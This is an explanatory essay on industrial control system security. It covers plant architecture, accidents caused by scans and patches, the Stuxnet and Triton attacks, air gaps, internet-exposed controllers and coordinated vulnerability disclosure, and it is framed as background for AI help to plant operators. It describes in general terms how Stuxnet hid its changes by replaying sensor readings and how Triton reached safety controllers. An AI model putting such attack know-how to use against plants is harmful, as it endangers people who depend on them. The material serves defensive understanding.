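# What the security norms of industrial control systems imply for AI assistance

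## Industrial control systems and why their security differs from office computing

An industrial control system (ICS) is the set of computers and devices that runs an industrial process, such as treating water, refining oil or generating power. Control systems are a type of operational technology (OT), which includes every computer or device that monitors or changes something physical, even the heating controls in an office block. OT is usually contrasted with information technology (IT), the computing done in offices, where the product is information.

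For a long time, industrial control systems had little to do with office computing. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes early control systems as isolated machines with specialised hardware and their own protocols. Plants then adopted ordinary computers, operating systems and networks, partly to give the business side a view of production and partly to let engineers make repairs remotely. This brought in ordinary security problems and the usual remedies for them, some of which have themselves caused damage.

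### The parts of a plant

A hypothetical town water works adds chlorine to drinking water. Too little chlorine leaves germs alive, and too much is harmful to drink. The works has one programmable logic controller (PLC) for the dosing, a separate safety shut-off, a remote maintenance link for the contractor who installed the equipment, and two technicians, who also look after the pumps, pipes and office printer.

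A control loop regulates the dosing. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine and sends the reading to the PLC, a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives pumps, valves and motors. The PLC compares the reading with the set point, the level the technicians want, and uses the difference to calculate how fast the dosing pump should run. The pump is the actuator, the part that acts on the process. It changes the dose, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. Stouffer and colleagues give cycle times for such loops ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each adjustment is used to calculate the next, whereas in an open loop the pump would run at a fixed rate regardless of the sensor reading.

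The loop runs without anyone watching it, but people still need to monitor and adjust it. The operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), shows the chlorine level and any alarms, and lets a technician change the set point. The engineering workstation is a computer with the software for writing the PLC's program, so someone using it can change how the controller responds to a reading as well as the target it aims for. A data historian is a database of past readings, which technicians need for spotting trends and satisfying the regulator.

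The safety shut-off is separate from all this. It has its own sensor and logic, and it stops the dosing when the chlorine passes a fixed limit, whatever the PLC is doing. This kind of equipment is called a safety instrumented system. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear stations have far larger ones.

Engineers place these parts on a ladder of levels, the Purdue model, which a team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published in 1992.

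| Level | What belongs there | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices: sensors and actuators | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump |
| 1 | Local controllers | The dosing PLC |
| 2 | Supervision of one part of the process | Operator screen |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site | Historian, engineering workstation |
| 4 | Business systems of the site | Chlorine orders, work schedules |
| 5 | Network of the wider organisation | The town's email and billing |

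The levels are less cleanly separated than the table suggests. Level 5 is a later addition, as Nasby (2019) notes in a handout for water engineers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, merges it with level 4. Packt's textbook chapter *The Purdue model for industrial control systems* places engineering workstations at both level 2 and level 3. The safety shut-off performs the functions of levels 0 and 1 but is traditionally kept separate from the other equipment. The remote maintenance link crosses the whole hierarchy, since it lets a contractor at home reach the workstation.

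The levels describe functions, not where machines are located. In *Excerpt #2*, a chapter from his book on industrial cybersecurity, Mustard argues that moving an application to a rented server doesn't change its level, so he disagrees with engineers who think cloud computing has made the model obsolete. His rule about dependence matters more for security. It requires each level to keep working when the levels above it fail, and the process to either carry on safely or shut down if the local controller fails. The town's email can therefore fail without affecting the water. If the operator screen fails, the PLC keeps dosing to the last set point. If the PLC fails, the pump stops and a technician takes over by hand.

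### Why the priorities change

Office security staff protect three properties of data: confidentiality (the wrong people cannot see it), integrity (it is correct) and availability (it is there when someone needs it). Confidentiality tends to rank near the top. For plants, Stouffer and colleagues rank integrity and availability above confidentiality, and safety above all three. At the water works, for example, the chlorine reading is hardly a secret, but if it is wrong, or if the PLC stops and nobody notices, people may drink unsafe water. Confidentiality still matters to some degree. CISA warns that network diagrams and descriptions of the control logic have lasting value to an attacker.

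This ordering produces habits that would look like negligence in an office. Locking the screen after three wrong passwords is good practice on a laptop, but on the operator screen it could shut a technician out during an emergency. Stouffer and colleagues call any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

The same reasoning can also serve as an excuse. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Industrial Control System Security within NASA's Critical and Supporting Infrastructure* (2017) audited the systems behind the agency's wind tunnels, rocket tests and utilities. All but one of the control environments it assessed relied on shared logins. Officials explained that some systems ran continuously and could not tolerate people logging off, but elsewhere the agency had never required individual accounts. System owners had often accepted the risk on paper without adding a compensating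 control, which is a measure, such as a camera on the door, that lowers the risk from a flaw without removing the flaw.

Control equipment is harder to secure because it is often old. Stouffer and colleagues put the life of office equipment at three to five years and that of control equipment at 10 to 15, sometimes longer. The town has little reason to replace a PLC that still doses correctly, and replacing it means stopping the process, testing the new controller with the old pump and sensor, and perhaps validating the whole system again. Support often comes only from the vendor that makes the equipment or its software, and the town may lose that support if it installs another company's security product without the vendor's approval. Some plants therefore run on operating systems that stopped receiving fixes long ago.

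### How a scan or a restart upsets a process

Office IT departments routinely scan their networks by sending a message to every address to learn which machines answer, or by probing machines for known flaws. *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes accidents that happened when people did this in plants. During one scan, a nine-foot robot arm on standby started up and swung through 180 degrees, but the person in the room was out of reach. An inventory scan at a chip factory froze a system and destroyed $50,000 worth of wafers. Consultants testing a gas utility's office network strayed into the control system and locked it up, which stopped the utility from sending gas through its pipelines for four hours.

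Duggan explains that the processors in such equipment are often generations old and the networks slow, so a burst of traffic that an office computer would handle easily can overwhelm them. Sloppy programming also goes unnoticed for years in a device that only receives the same few messages, until a scanner sends it something else.

These anecdotes lack places and dates, and they are more than twenty years old. Official investigations provide stronger evidence. In August 2006, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama shut down a reactor by hand after losing both of the pumps that circulate water through its core. *Effects of Ethernet-Based, Non-Safety Related Controls on the Safe and Continued Operation* (2007), a notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reports that the pump controllers had stopped responding because of excessive traffic on the plant network,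 and that tests on site confirmed they could fail this way. The plant never determined whether a faulty PLC had caused the excessive traffic or had itself failed because of it. No attacker was involved. The plant disconnected the controllers from the network before restarting the reactor, and its remedy was to put a firewall, which filters network traffic, in front of them.

Restarts have also caused damage. At NASA, a computer connected to a large engineering oven rebooted after receiving a security patch (a software fix) meant for standard IT systems. The reboot stopped the control software, the oven overheated, and a fire destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The reboot also disabled the alarm, so 3.5 hours passed before an employee found the fire. The patch was sensible for an office computer, but nobody had allowed for this computer's role in controlling the oven's temperature.

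For the same reason, a plant plans its outages days or weeks ahead and tests a change before making it. The two technicians at the water works cannot install an update without first testing it and scheduling any outage it requires.

### Safety and security

In an industrial plant, safety and security are different jobs, although English speakers use the words almost interchangeably. Safety here means functional safety, which is preventing the process from harming people, property or the environment, whatever the cause. Security means protecting information and computers against people who would read, alter or disable them. At the water works, the shut-off is there for safety, because sensors fail and pumps stick, while the remote maintenance link has a password in case someone tries to get in.

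A measure that works well against equipment failure may do little against an intruder. A second dosing pump protects well against mechanical failure, since two pumps seldom break on the same day. But an intruder who can stop one can probably stop both, and Stouffer and colleagues caution that redundancy may not suffice against a malicious attack.

The jobs also interfere with each other. Stouffer and colleagues report that in 2008, a software update on a single computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia led to a reboot that reset data on the control system. The safety systems registered the missing data as a drop in cooling water and shut the plant down for 48 hours. They worked as designed, but the information was false. An attacker can deliberately target the physical process or the safety system itself, as the malicious programs Stuxnet and Triton later showed.

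### Who knows what

Suppose that someone finds a flaw in the dosing PLC. No single party can judge how much it matters.

The operator (the organisation that owns or runs the plant, and its staff) knows the process. Its technicians can tell what a stopped PLC would do to the water at six in the morning, and they decide when anything gets installed. They may know less about their own network than they think, though. NASA's auditors found connections to larger networks in control systems that officials believed were isolated. The vendor knows how the PLC works inside and is usually the only party able to write a proper fix, but it knows little about how each customer has wired it up. The system integrator, the contractor who designed and installed the plant, may understand its drawings and shortcuts better than the people running it. *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, a guide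 by the industry alliance ISAGCA to the main international standards for control-system security, treats security as a responsibility shared by owners, suppliers and service providers. That division of labour seems right, but each party may assume that another has dealt with the problem.

An independent researcher may learn of a flaw before the vendor does, but has no control over the equipment and can decide only whom to tell and when. A national cyber agency such as CISA hears from many plants and vendors. It publishes advisories, which are public notices that describe a flaw, the products affected and what to do about it. Advisories help only those who read them, and NASA's auditors found that NASA was not using the ones sent out by the US government's control-systems team.

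The AI developer, the company that trains a model and offers it to others, is new to this setting. A language model is a machine-learning system that takes a request in ordinary language and generates a reply. An AI agent is software, often containing a language model, that can also make decisions and act on its own.

The developer can test what its model can do, and it decides what the model will refuse and who may use it, but the developer has never seen the water works. A question about the dosing PLC may come from a technician fixing a fault, a researcher with the same PLC on a bench, or an intruder, and the wording alone is often not enough to tell which.

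The sector's norms about flaws, patches and running equipment developed around human engineers and fairly simple tools. NIST has begun to revise its handbook, and its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) lists artificial intelligence among the technologies on which it may add guidance. For now, people have to work out from the existing norms which kinds of AI help to plant operators and security researchers those norms support. Where a stronger model seems too risky to offer to everyone, they also have to work out how its developer could restrict access for this sector and how an outsider could check that the restrictions work.

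## Two assumptions about plant security that Stuxnet and Triton broke

Operators could live with old, unpatched controllers partly because they believed that nobody outside could reach the control system and that the safety system would stop the process if something went wrong. Stuxnet, a malicious program that came to light in 2010, undermined the belief in isolation, and Triton, which investigators found in 2017, undermined the trust in safety systems.

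### What counts as isolated

A control system has an air gap when it isn't connected to any other network. The hypothetical water works doesn't have one, because its contractor's maintenance link is a connection even when nobody is using it. Data can still cross an air gap, for example when a technician carries a file over on a memory stick.

People often use the term for weaker arrangements such as segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them, usually with firewalls. If the town put its billing computers and its dosing PLC in separate zones, an intruder in the billing system would have to get past a firewall, but a path would still exist, and a mistake in the firewall's settings could open it.

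A one-way gateway, or data diode, is hardware that can physically carry data in only one direction. The water works could use one to send chlorine readings to the town hall, and no command could come back the same way. A diode guarantees only the direction of the data, according to *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published in January 2026. A diode installed to bring data into a plant will pass a malicious file as readily as a harmless one.

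Some devices have no protection except that nobody has published their internet address. This barely isolates them, because search services index industrial devices that answer on the public internet, and anyone can look them up. NCSC warns that attackers are highly likely to find and target a system that these services can detect.

### How Stuxnet reached an isolated plant

VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported Stuxnet in June 2010. Analysts at Symantec worked out that its purpose was to reprogram PLCs and hide the changes from operators. They guessed that the target was a pipeline or power plant, probably in Iran. It turned out to be the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges separate uranium isotopes by spinning uranium gas at very high speed.

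In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a control-system security consultant, compared Stuxnet's code with public information about the plant, including press photographs of its control-room screens. He found two attacks that had little in common. The older one interfered with the equipment that protects the centrifuges when gas pressure builds up. It recorded normal sensor readings and replayed them during the attack, so the operators' screens and the automatic alarms showed a healthy process while the pressure rose. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that this version was in circulation as early as November 2007, more than two years before anyone recognised Stuxnet.

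The version of Stuxnet that analysts caught in 2010 changed the speed of the centrifuges. According to Langner, it suspended the normal control program, so any screen that took its speeds from the PLC would have kept showing the last values from before the attack. These would have looked right, because the speed is normally constant. Most accounts say it also replayed readings, which Langner says is a mistake. He adds that staff might have heard the centrifuges slow almost to a stop and then speed up again if they had taken off their hearing protection.

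Both versions exploited the fact that operators see the process through the controller. If someone did the same at the water works, the screen would show the usual chlorine level whatever was in the pipe. The technicians would need information that doesn't pass through the PLC, such as the result of testing a water sample by hand.

Langner thinks Stuxnet got into Natanz through contractors. They had legitimate access and weaker security than the plant, and they brought in their laptops and memory sticks and connected them. Symantec had reached a similar view, though it labelled its reconstruction as speculation. It suggested that removable drives carried Stuxnet the last step, to the computers used to program the controllers, which were never connected to an outside network.

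The infection data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. By late September 2010 it had counted about 100,000 infected computers worldwide, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Langner suggests that the same contractors took Stuxnet to their other customers. He considers the popular story that a programming error let it escape from Natanz onto the internet technically impossible.

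The extent of the damage is much less certain. Nobody outside the plant has established how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and the centrifuges were unreliable anyway. Langner estimates that it set the enrichment programme back by two years. He also thinks the attackers meant to wear the centrifuges out gradually, since sudden mass destruction would have given them away.

A water works may face similar attacks even from people without the resources to build Stuxnet. According to Langner, gathering intelligence on Natanz and testing the attack on working centrifuges took a state's resources, but he expects imitators to choose easier targets. Ordinary plants are easier because they are more accessible and use standard products from a handful of vendors.

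### What Siemens and ICS-CERT advised

Stuxnet affected Siemens control software and PLCs. Most of the early public advice came from Siemens and ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for control systems, whose work CISA has since taken over. In *USB Malware Targeting Siemens Control Software* (2010), ICS-CERT referred owners to a Siemens security update and a cleaning tool, and told them to consult their vendor and test before changing anything or even running an antivirus scan.

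The September update, ICS-CERT's *Stuxnet Malware Mitigation (Update B)*, recommended that owners use technical measures to disable USB drives and consider Microsoft's patches for the flaws Stuxnet used to spread. Anyone who found Stuxnet on a computer with the Siemens software was to call Siemens and ICS-CERT, because the cleaning tool could leave remnants and nobody yet knew whether they were harmless. By then, Siemens knew of 15 infections and said that none had disrupted a plant.

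Stuxnet used a default password in Siemens's monitoring software. In July 2010, Siemens declined to advise customers to change default settings because doing so could affect plant operations, as IT Business reported in *Leave passwords alone, Siemens warns customers hit by Stuxnet worm*. Browns Ferry and the NASA oven are reasons for such caution, but here it left a security weakness in place. An update that dealt with the problem came two years later. According to ICS-CERT's *Siemens SIMATIC WinCC Insecure SQL Server Authentication* (2012), customers could neither change nor disable these credentials in earlier versions.

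Langner was scathing about the official analysis because ICS-CERT had tested Stuxnet on computers with and without the Siemens software but had not attached a PLC, and that software does nothing meaningful without one. Three years later, he complained that people were still recommending air gaps, antivirus software and patches. He pointed out that, at the controller level, Stuxnet had used legitimate product features. Unlike a flaw, which a vendor can fix, a feature that customers depend on may stay for years. Langner is right about the controllers but a little unfair to the advice as a whole, since restricting memory sticks did address the way Stuxnet travelled.

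### Byres against the air gap

Eric Byres, a controls engineer, made the best-known case against relying on isolation. In 2013 he was chief technology officer of Tofino Security, which sold firewalls for control systems and so had a commercial interest in the argument. Automation World's *Unicorns & Air Gaps* (2013) summarises a talk in which he called the air gap a myth and said that vendors used it to excuse flaws in their products and managers used it to justify weak policies, on the grounds that nothing harmful could cross the gap.

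Byres argued that a plant needs a steady supply of files, such as improved control logic from a consultant, updates from a software company, and new recipes from the laboratory. If the plant cuts its network connection, someone will bring these files in on a laptop or a memory stick, which is just as easy to infect and harder to track.

He could also point to evidence that few plants had the air gap they thought they had. Sean McGurk, a former head of the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity centre, said that in hundreds of assessments of private companies his teams had never found a control network separate from the business network, and had found an average of 11 direct connections between the two. Siemens recommended an air gap in a 2011 security notice and dropped the recommendation a few months later.

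In Tofino Security's *SCADA Air Gaps*, Byres explained that he objected to the belief in complete isolation, not to the technologies that separate networks. People who think their system is completely isolated watch the obvious network traffic and forget the files that staff carry in by hand. He allowed for exceptions, perhaps including nuclear reactor controls.

His argument shows that an air gap is not enough, but not that one is worthless. A firewall wouldn't have stopped a memory stick either, and Stuxnet's makers apparently had to rely on contractors and their laptops to get in, which is some evidence that the air gap helped.

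### How many controllers are on the internet

Many plants have no gap between their controllers and the internet. In August 2026, Forescout, which sells security products for industrial networks, counted 4,407 controllers from one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, that could be reached from the public internet. About 65% were in the United States. The total was down 44% from 7,814 in March 2020 but up slightly from June 2026.

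More than 70% of the American ones were on mobile phone networks, which suggests someone had connected them through a cellular modem. The contractor at the water works might well have done this to avoid driving to the site. Rockwell has told its customers for years to take controllers off the internet, and it repeated the advice in March (Rockwell Automation, 2026).

Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026) gives a far larger figure of about 19.6 million OT-related systems visible on the internet in 2024, up 332% in a year. The company produced the figure for a joint report with Siemens and Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Palo Alto Networks and Siemens also sell OT security.

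The two figures differ by a factor of more than 4,000 mainly because they count different things. Forescout looked for one manufacturer's controllers on one day, while Palo Alto Networks counted both devices and services, from any manufacturer, over a year. Many of those devices and services are used for building management and seldom run an industrial process.

Help Net Security's *Industrial networks continue to leak onto the internet* reports that the 19.6 million items sat on 1.77 million internet addresses, about 11 per address. The number of addresses grew by 42% while the number of items more than quadrupled, so some of the growth may come from more services at the same sites, or from software that had become better at recognising them.

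Even counts of the same equipment differ. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, Adrian Cheek (2026) examined several counts of Rockwell devices in the United States. Cheek works for Flare, which sells monitoring of exposed systems.

| US count, July and August 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Censys, a company that scans the internet | 2,945 |
| Forescout | 2,844 |
| Cheek, before corrections | 1,610 |
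| Cheek, without decoys and rented cloud servers | 1,512 |
| Cheek, everything seen over a month | 2,810 |
| Cheek, estimated separate installations at any one time | 1,600 to 2,100 |

Cheek attributes the gap between Censys and Flare to differences in how search engines recognise devices. But Forescout used the same search engine as Flare and got a result close to Censys's, so search terms probably matter a good deal too.

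Other differences come from what is behind an address. One site often has several devices, and when Cheek grouped neighbouring addresses, 434 addresses became 285 probable installations. Over a third of the devices in the Censys count were cellular modems with a controller behind them. Some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Cheek found 42 with the same serial number, although each real controller has its own. Many connections are also intermittent, so observing for a month finds nearly twice as many devices as looking once. The usual counts all miss some very old controllers that use a different protocol.

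None of these figures measures how many plants an attacker could harm, because an address that responds may lead to a dangerous process or to a disused pump. For the two technicians at the water works, the national total matters less than whether their own modem responds. Cheek recommends asking contractors what they have installed and checking on more than one day, since a link that is temporarily down looks the same as one that somebody has removed.

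### What isolation still buys

In joint principles led by NCSC, the agencies accept that most plants will have connections, and ask operators to justify each one. A senior person should own the risk, and the operator should record what the connection is for and what would happen if an intruder used it. The agencies describe these as goals, not minimum requirements, and acknowledge that many organisations can't do everything at once.

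Their central technical advice is that connections should start from inside the plant, so that no control equipment accepts incoming connections from the internet. An outsider connects to an intermediate computer in a separate buffer zone, and that computer verifies the person's identity, records the session and relays it. The connection should exist only while someone needs it. At the water works, the contractor would phone first, a technician would switch the link on, and the contractor would reach the workstation through the intermediate computer. The link would be off for the rest of the month, so a scan of the internet would not find the workstation.

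This does little against an attacker prepared to compromise the contractor, but it hides the plant from anyone who picks targets from a search engine. NCSC reports that politically motivated hackers attack exposed equipment opportunistically. In July 2026, intruders interfered with internet-facing controllers at water utilities in several US states.

Isolation can also contain an intrusion. NCSC gives the example of someone connecting a malware-infected laptop to a production network, which is close to what Langner thinks happened at Natanz. On an undivided network, the malware may spread to every machine. If the plant restricts traffic so that a sensor can exchange data only with its own controller, the same laptop can do less harm. Much of this protection has to come from firewalls and similar equipment, because controllers are hard to update. A plant can usually patch or replace a firewall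 without stopping the process.

A plant that has kept its connections few and well documented can also cut them in an emergency. NCSC asks operators to prepare and regularly test an isolation plan. They may disconnect the whole site or only one compromised supplier, and a data diode can keep sending readings out while all other connections are cut. The plan must also cover contracts, because a supplier who normally works remotely has to agree to come to the site. Isolation depends on Mustard's rule that each level should keep working when the levels above it fail.

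### Why engineers trusted the safety system

Stuxnet had already interfered with the equipment that protected the centrifuges at Natanz. Safety systems protect people, and regulators often require them. They have redundant parts and check their own program for errors, but Langner noted in 2013 that nobody had designed these features to withstand a cyber attack.

Engineers had good reason to trust a plant's safeguards against accidents, and could estimate the risk that remained. They list everything that would have to go wrong before someone is hurt, including the failure of each safeguard, or protection layer. They then estimate how likely each of these is and multiply the probabilities.

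Suppose that at the water works something pushes the chlorine to a dangerous level once in ten years, which is 0.1 times a year. The chance that the technicians miss the alarm is 0.1, and the chance that the automatic shut-off fails when needed is 0.01. These numbers are invented, but they are of a plausible size. The expected frequency of dangerous water leaving the works is then:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, or once in 10,000 years.

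Now suppose that somebody has disabled the shut-off and nobody knows. Its chance of failing is no longer 0.01 but 1:

0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years.

With the shut-off disabled, the danger is a hundred times greater, but nothing looks different on an ordinary day because the shut-off acts only when the chlorine is too high. Even one month with it disabled adds about 0.0008 to the expected number of accidents, roughly eight times the number normally expected in a whole year.

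### Triton

In 2017 an intruder installed malware on the safety system of a refinery in the Middle East. The system ran on Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers, which plants around the world use. It shut the refinery's process down in June and again in August, although the process was running normally. Engineers treated the June shutdown as an equipment fault, but the August one led to an investigation that uncovered the malware.

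FireEye, the security company that investigated, concluded that the intruder had caused the shutdowns by accident. These controllers run the same program on several processors and compare them. When the intruder's changes failed that comparison, the controllers reacted as they would to any internal fault and brought the refinery to a safe state. Redundancy did stop this intruder, despite the warning from Stouffer and colleagues, but only because the intruder had made a mistake. FireEye believed the intruder was trying to develop a way to cause physical damage.

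Two ordinary lapses had made the intrusion possible. The safety system was less separate than it should have been, so the intruder could use the network to reach the workstation that programs the safety controllers. Each controller also has a physical key switch that determines whether it accepts program changes. Staff should turn the switch to the programming position only for maintenance, but at the refinery they had left it there during normal operation.

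The public learned of the attack in December 2017, four months after the second shutdown, when FireEye published an account and called the malware Triton. Dragos, an industrial security company, had already warned its own customers and published an analysis under the name Trisis, and ICS-CERT followed with one under the name HatMan. Schneider Electric advised customers to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the cabinets and leave the key out of the programming position. In January 2018, Schneider added that the malware had also used a previously unknown flaw in older versions of the controller.

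People disagreed over whether the malware itself should be public. Part of it appeared in December on VirusTotal, a website where people share suspicious files, and copies continued to circulate after it was removed. Defenders who wanted samples to be public argued that they couldn't otherwise test whether their tools would detect it. Others feared giving attackers a head start on equipment that very few of them understood. Both concerns seem reasonable to me as a matter of timing, since a plant with the same controllers benefits from a sample only if it has someone who can use it.

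In March 2022 the US Department of Justice unsealed an indictment of an employee of a research institute under Russia's defence ministry. Prosecutors alleged that he and others had installed Triton so that the refinery could run dangerously while appearing to run normally. They also alleged that the group had later tried and failed to break into the computers of a US company that owned similar refineries.

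### When the layers fail together

The multiplication at the water works is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the others more likely. If they are connected, the second number has to be the chance that staff miss the alarm given that the chlorine has risen, and the third the chance that the shut-off fails given both the rise and the missed alarm.

Safety engineers know this problem from accidents. For example, one technician might miscalibrate both the PLC's sensor and the shut-off's sensor on the same morning. Engineers reduce such common causes of failure by using separate sensors, separate power supplies and sometimes different makes of equipment, and they add an allowance for those that remain.

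An attacker can deliberately act as a common cause of failure. Someone who controls the PLC can raise the dose and freeze the reading on the technicians' screen, so the chance that they miss the change rises from 0.1 to nearly 1. If the shut-off is programmable and the same workstation can reach it, the attacker can disable it first. One attack then causes all three failures, so multiplying their probabilities makes the plant look far safer than it is.

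Suppose that, in the same example, an intruder has a 0.001 chance each year of defeating all the layers together. That is ten times the 0.0001 that the works expects from accidents, so a better shut-off valve would hardly change the total. The 0.001 figure is also much harder to justify than the others. Engineers can estimate how often valves stick from records of many valves, but they have no comparable records of attackers, who choose their targets and change their methods.

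The calculation is still useful for accidents, which remain the more familiar danger in most plants. But the possibility of an attack suggests spending effort on keeping the layers separate. At the water works, the technicians could program the shut-off from a separate computer with no network connection, keep the shut-off's key in the running position, and set an alarm for when someone turns it. They could also add a limit that involves no software, such as a small chlorine tank that they refill by hand each day. An intruder might still empty the tank into the water, but a small enough tank would keep the dose below the dangerous level.

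## How flaws in industrial equipment are disclosed

Schneider Electric learned of one flaw in its safety controllers only after the Triton malware had exploited it. Researchers often find a flaw before any attacker does, and then have to decide whom to tell. The industry's usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the vendor privately and publishes the flaw once a fix exists or a deadline passes.

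### From private report to fix

Suppose a researcher buys the same dosing PLC that the water works uses, sets it up on a bench, and finds that anyone on its network can stop it without a password. Testing on a bench is safer because the same test at the works could stop the chlorine dosing.

A researcher who finds a flaw can report it to the vendor directly or through a coordinator, an organisation that handles the correspondence and helps settle disagreements. CISA is the coordinator for control systems in the United States, with support from Idaho National Laboratory. Bean (2026), who leads the laboratory's disclosure team, describes the steps in *Vulnerability Disclosure handling*. An analyst searches old cases and published records to make sure the flaw is new, opens a case, and puts the researcher in touch with the vendor. They correspond on an online platform. In September 2026 CISA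 moved from a Carnegie Mellon University system to one it manages itself (Poireault, 2026, *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*).

The vendor then has to triage the report by working out whether it is correct and how urgent it is. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by CISA and its US, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, suggests that vendors reply within two or three business days and keep these reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff might overlook one or accidentally make it public. If the vendor doesn't cooperate, a test laboratory in Idaho can examine the flaw instead.

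Next, the vendor writes a patch if it can. If it can't, the coordinator looks for a workaround, such as a firewall rule, using any advice the vendor gives. The researcher checks that the remedy works. Bean's team also allows time for customers to install it when agreeing on a publication date.

Some vendors prefer to fix a flaw without disclosing it. CISA and its partners oppose these silent fixes because customers are less likely to install an update if they don't know what it is for. This is especially true in a plant, where an update may mean an outage. The technicians at the water works would be unlikely to stop the dosing to install an update described only as "general improvements".

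Researchers also need some assurance, because vendors have sometimes threatened them with legal action. CISA and its partners offer model wording in which a vendor promises not to sue anyone who follows its disclosure policy in good faith.

### The identifier and the severity score

During the case, the flaw gets a number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to a flaw by the same number. It also gets a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

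The score has two parts. In version 3.1, which many advisories still use, the formula for a flaw whose effects stay within one device is:

Ease of attack = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

C, I and A are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high loss. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

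An attacker can reach the dosing PLC over a network (0.85), under ordinary conditions (0.77), without logging in (0.85) and without anyone else's help (0.85). The score for ease of attack is therefore 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. The attack stops the PLC but doesn't reveal or alter any data, so the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. The two scores add up to 7.5 after rounding up, which counts as high severity.

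Suppose the flaw let an intruder read everything on the PLC but not stop it. C, rather than A, would be 0.56, and the score would still be 7.5. The formula treats the three properties alike, although a plant's operators care far more about a stopped pump than about somebody reading the chlorine level. It also has no term for harm to the people who drink the water. Version 4, released in 2023, lets a plant's staff include harm to people in the calculation, but the scores that vendors and CISA publish normally leave it out.

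### What an advisory contains

CISA's ICS advisories follow a template. *Instantel Micromate*, a 2025 advisory about a device that measures ground vibration, is typical. The table shows the information the same template would give the water works.

| Part | What the technicians learn | What they don't learn |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Vendor, product, type of flaw, severity score | Whether the score suits their plant |
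| Risk evaluation | What an attacker could do to the PLC | What would then happen to the water |
| Affected products | Names and versions | Whether they own one, unless they keep a list |
| Description | The kind of mistake, CVE number | How to exploit it |
| Background | Industries and countries that use the product | How many are in use |
| Researcher | Who reported the flaw | When they reported it |
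| Mitigations | Patch or workaround, and CISA's general advice | Usually, whether to stop the process first |
| Update history | What CISA changed and when | Changes that CISA no longer follows |

CISA deliberately leaves exploits out of its advisories. Most of the other gaps involve details of the plant that neither CISA nor the vendor knows, so the operator has to fill them in. CISA also omits the date a flaw was reported, which it does know and which readers could use to see how long the vendor took to respond.

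The advisories also include a statement on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The usual wording is that nobody has reported any known public exploitation to CISA, which is weaker than saying there has been none. Stuxnet, for example, operated at Natanz for years before anyone outside recognised it.

Some CISA advisories republish a vendor's notice, including one from the same month on a Johnson Controls product, so any mistake in the original may carry over. Dragos, which sells industrial security, regularly finds errors in advisories from both vendors and CISA.

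### ICS-CERT and the 45-day rule

ICS-CERT, which issued the Stuxnet advisories, was a team in the US Department of Homeland Security. The department later merged it into a larger cybersecurity centre, the NCCIC, which became part of CISA when Congress created that agency in November 2018. In January 2023, Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2023), a blog post that lists new advisories, still credited them to "NCCIC-ICS".

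If a vendor didn't answer or wouldn't agree to a reasonable timetable, ICS-CERT could publish the flaw 45 days after first contacting the vendor, even if no patch or workaround existed. CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon, uses the same period as a default for all kinds of software. It shortens the period for especially serious threats or when there is evidence of exploitation, and extends it when the fix requires something difficult, such as a change to a technical standard. Private firms set their own limits. Dragos' *Legal & Privacy* gives vendors 28 days to acknowledge a report.

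Control-system cases usually took much longer than 45 days. Chemical Facility Security News (2016) cites ICS-CERT figures showing that in 2015 the team resolved only 27% of its cases within 50 days, and 29% were still open after 200. It concludes that ICS-CERT's idea of a reasonable timetable was very generous. That is fair, although the rule allowed ICS-CERT to publish but did not require it to, and a vendor could avoid the rule indefinitely by continuing to answer. Such delays persisted. One organisation told GAO, the US government's audit office, that flaws reported through CISA often took more than a year to be made public.

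Two international standards describe the vendor's role in handling flaws, though neither sets a universal deadline. ISO/IEC 29147 covers the vendor's dealings with outsiders, such as how it receives reports and what it publishes. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal process, from investigating a report to releasing the fix.

While a case is open, the people involved may need to warn a few others. They can label a document under the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of sharing rules:

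- RED is for the individual recipients only.
- AMBER+STRICT may go to others in the recipient's organisation who need it.
- AMBER may also go to the organisation's clients who need it.
- GREEN may go to the wider security community but not to the public.
- CLEAR may go to anyone.

A security company that receives an AMBER notice about the dosing PLC could therefore warn the water works if the works is its client. The labels rely on trust. CISA and its partners caution that an unpublished flaw is more likely to leak as more people learn about it.

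### Beresford and the case for restraint

People in the industry mostly accept that a flaw should become public eventually. They disagree about how much detail to publish and whether to wait for a slow vendor. This argument became heated in 2011, and the later quarrel over samples of Triton was part of it.

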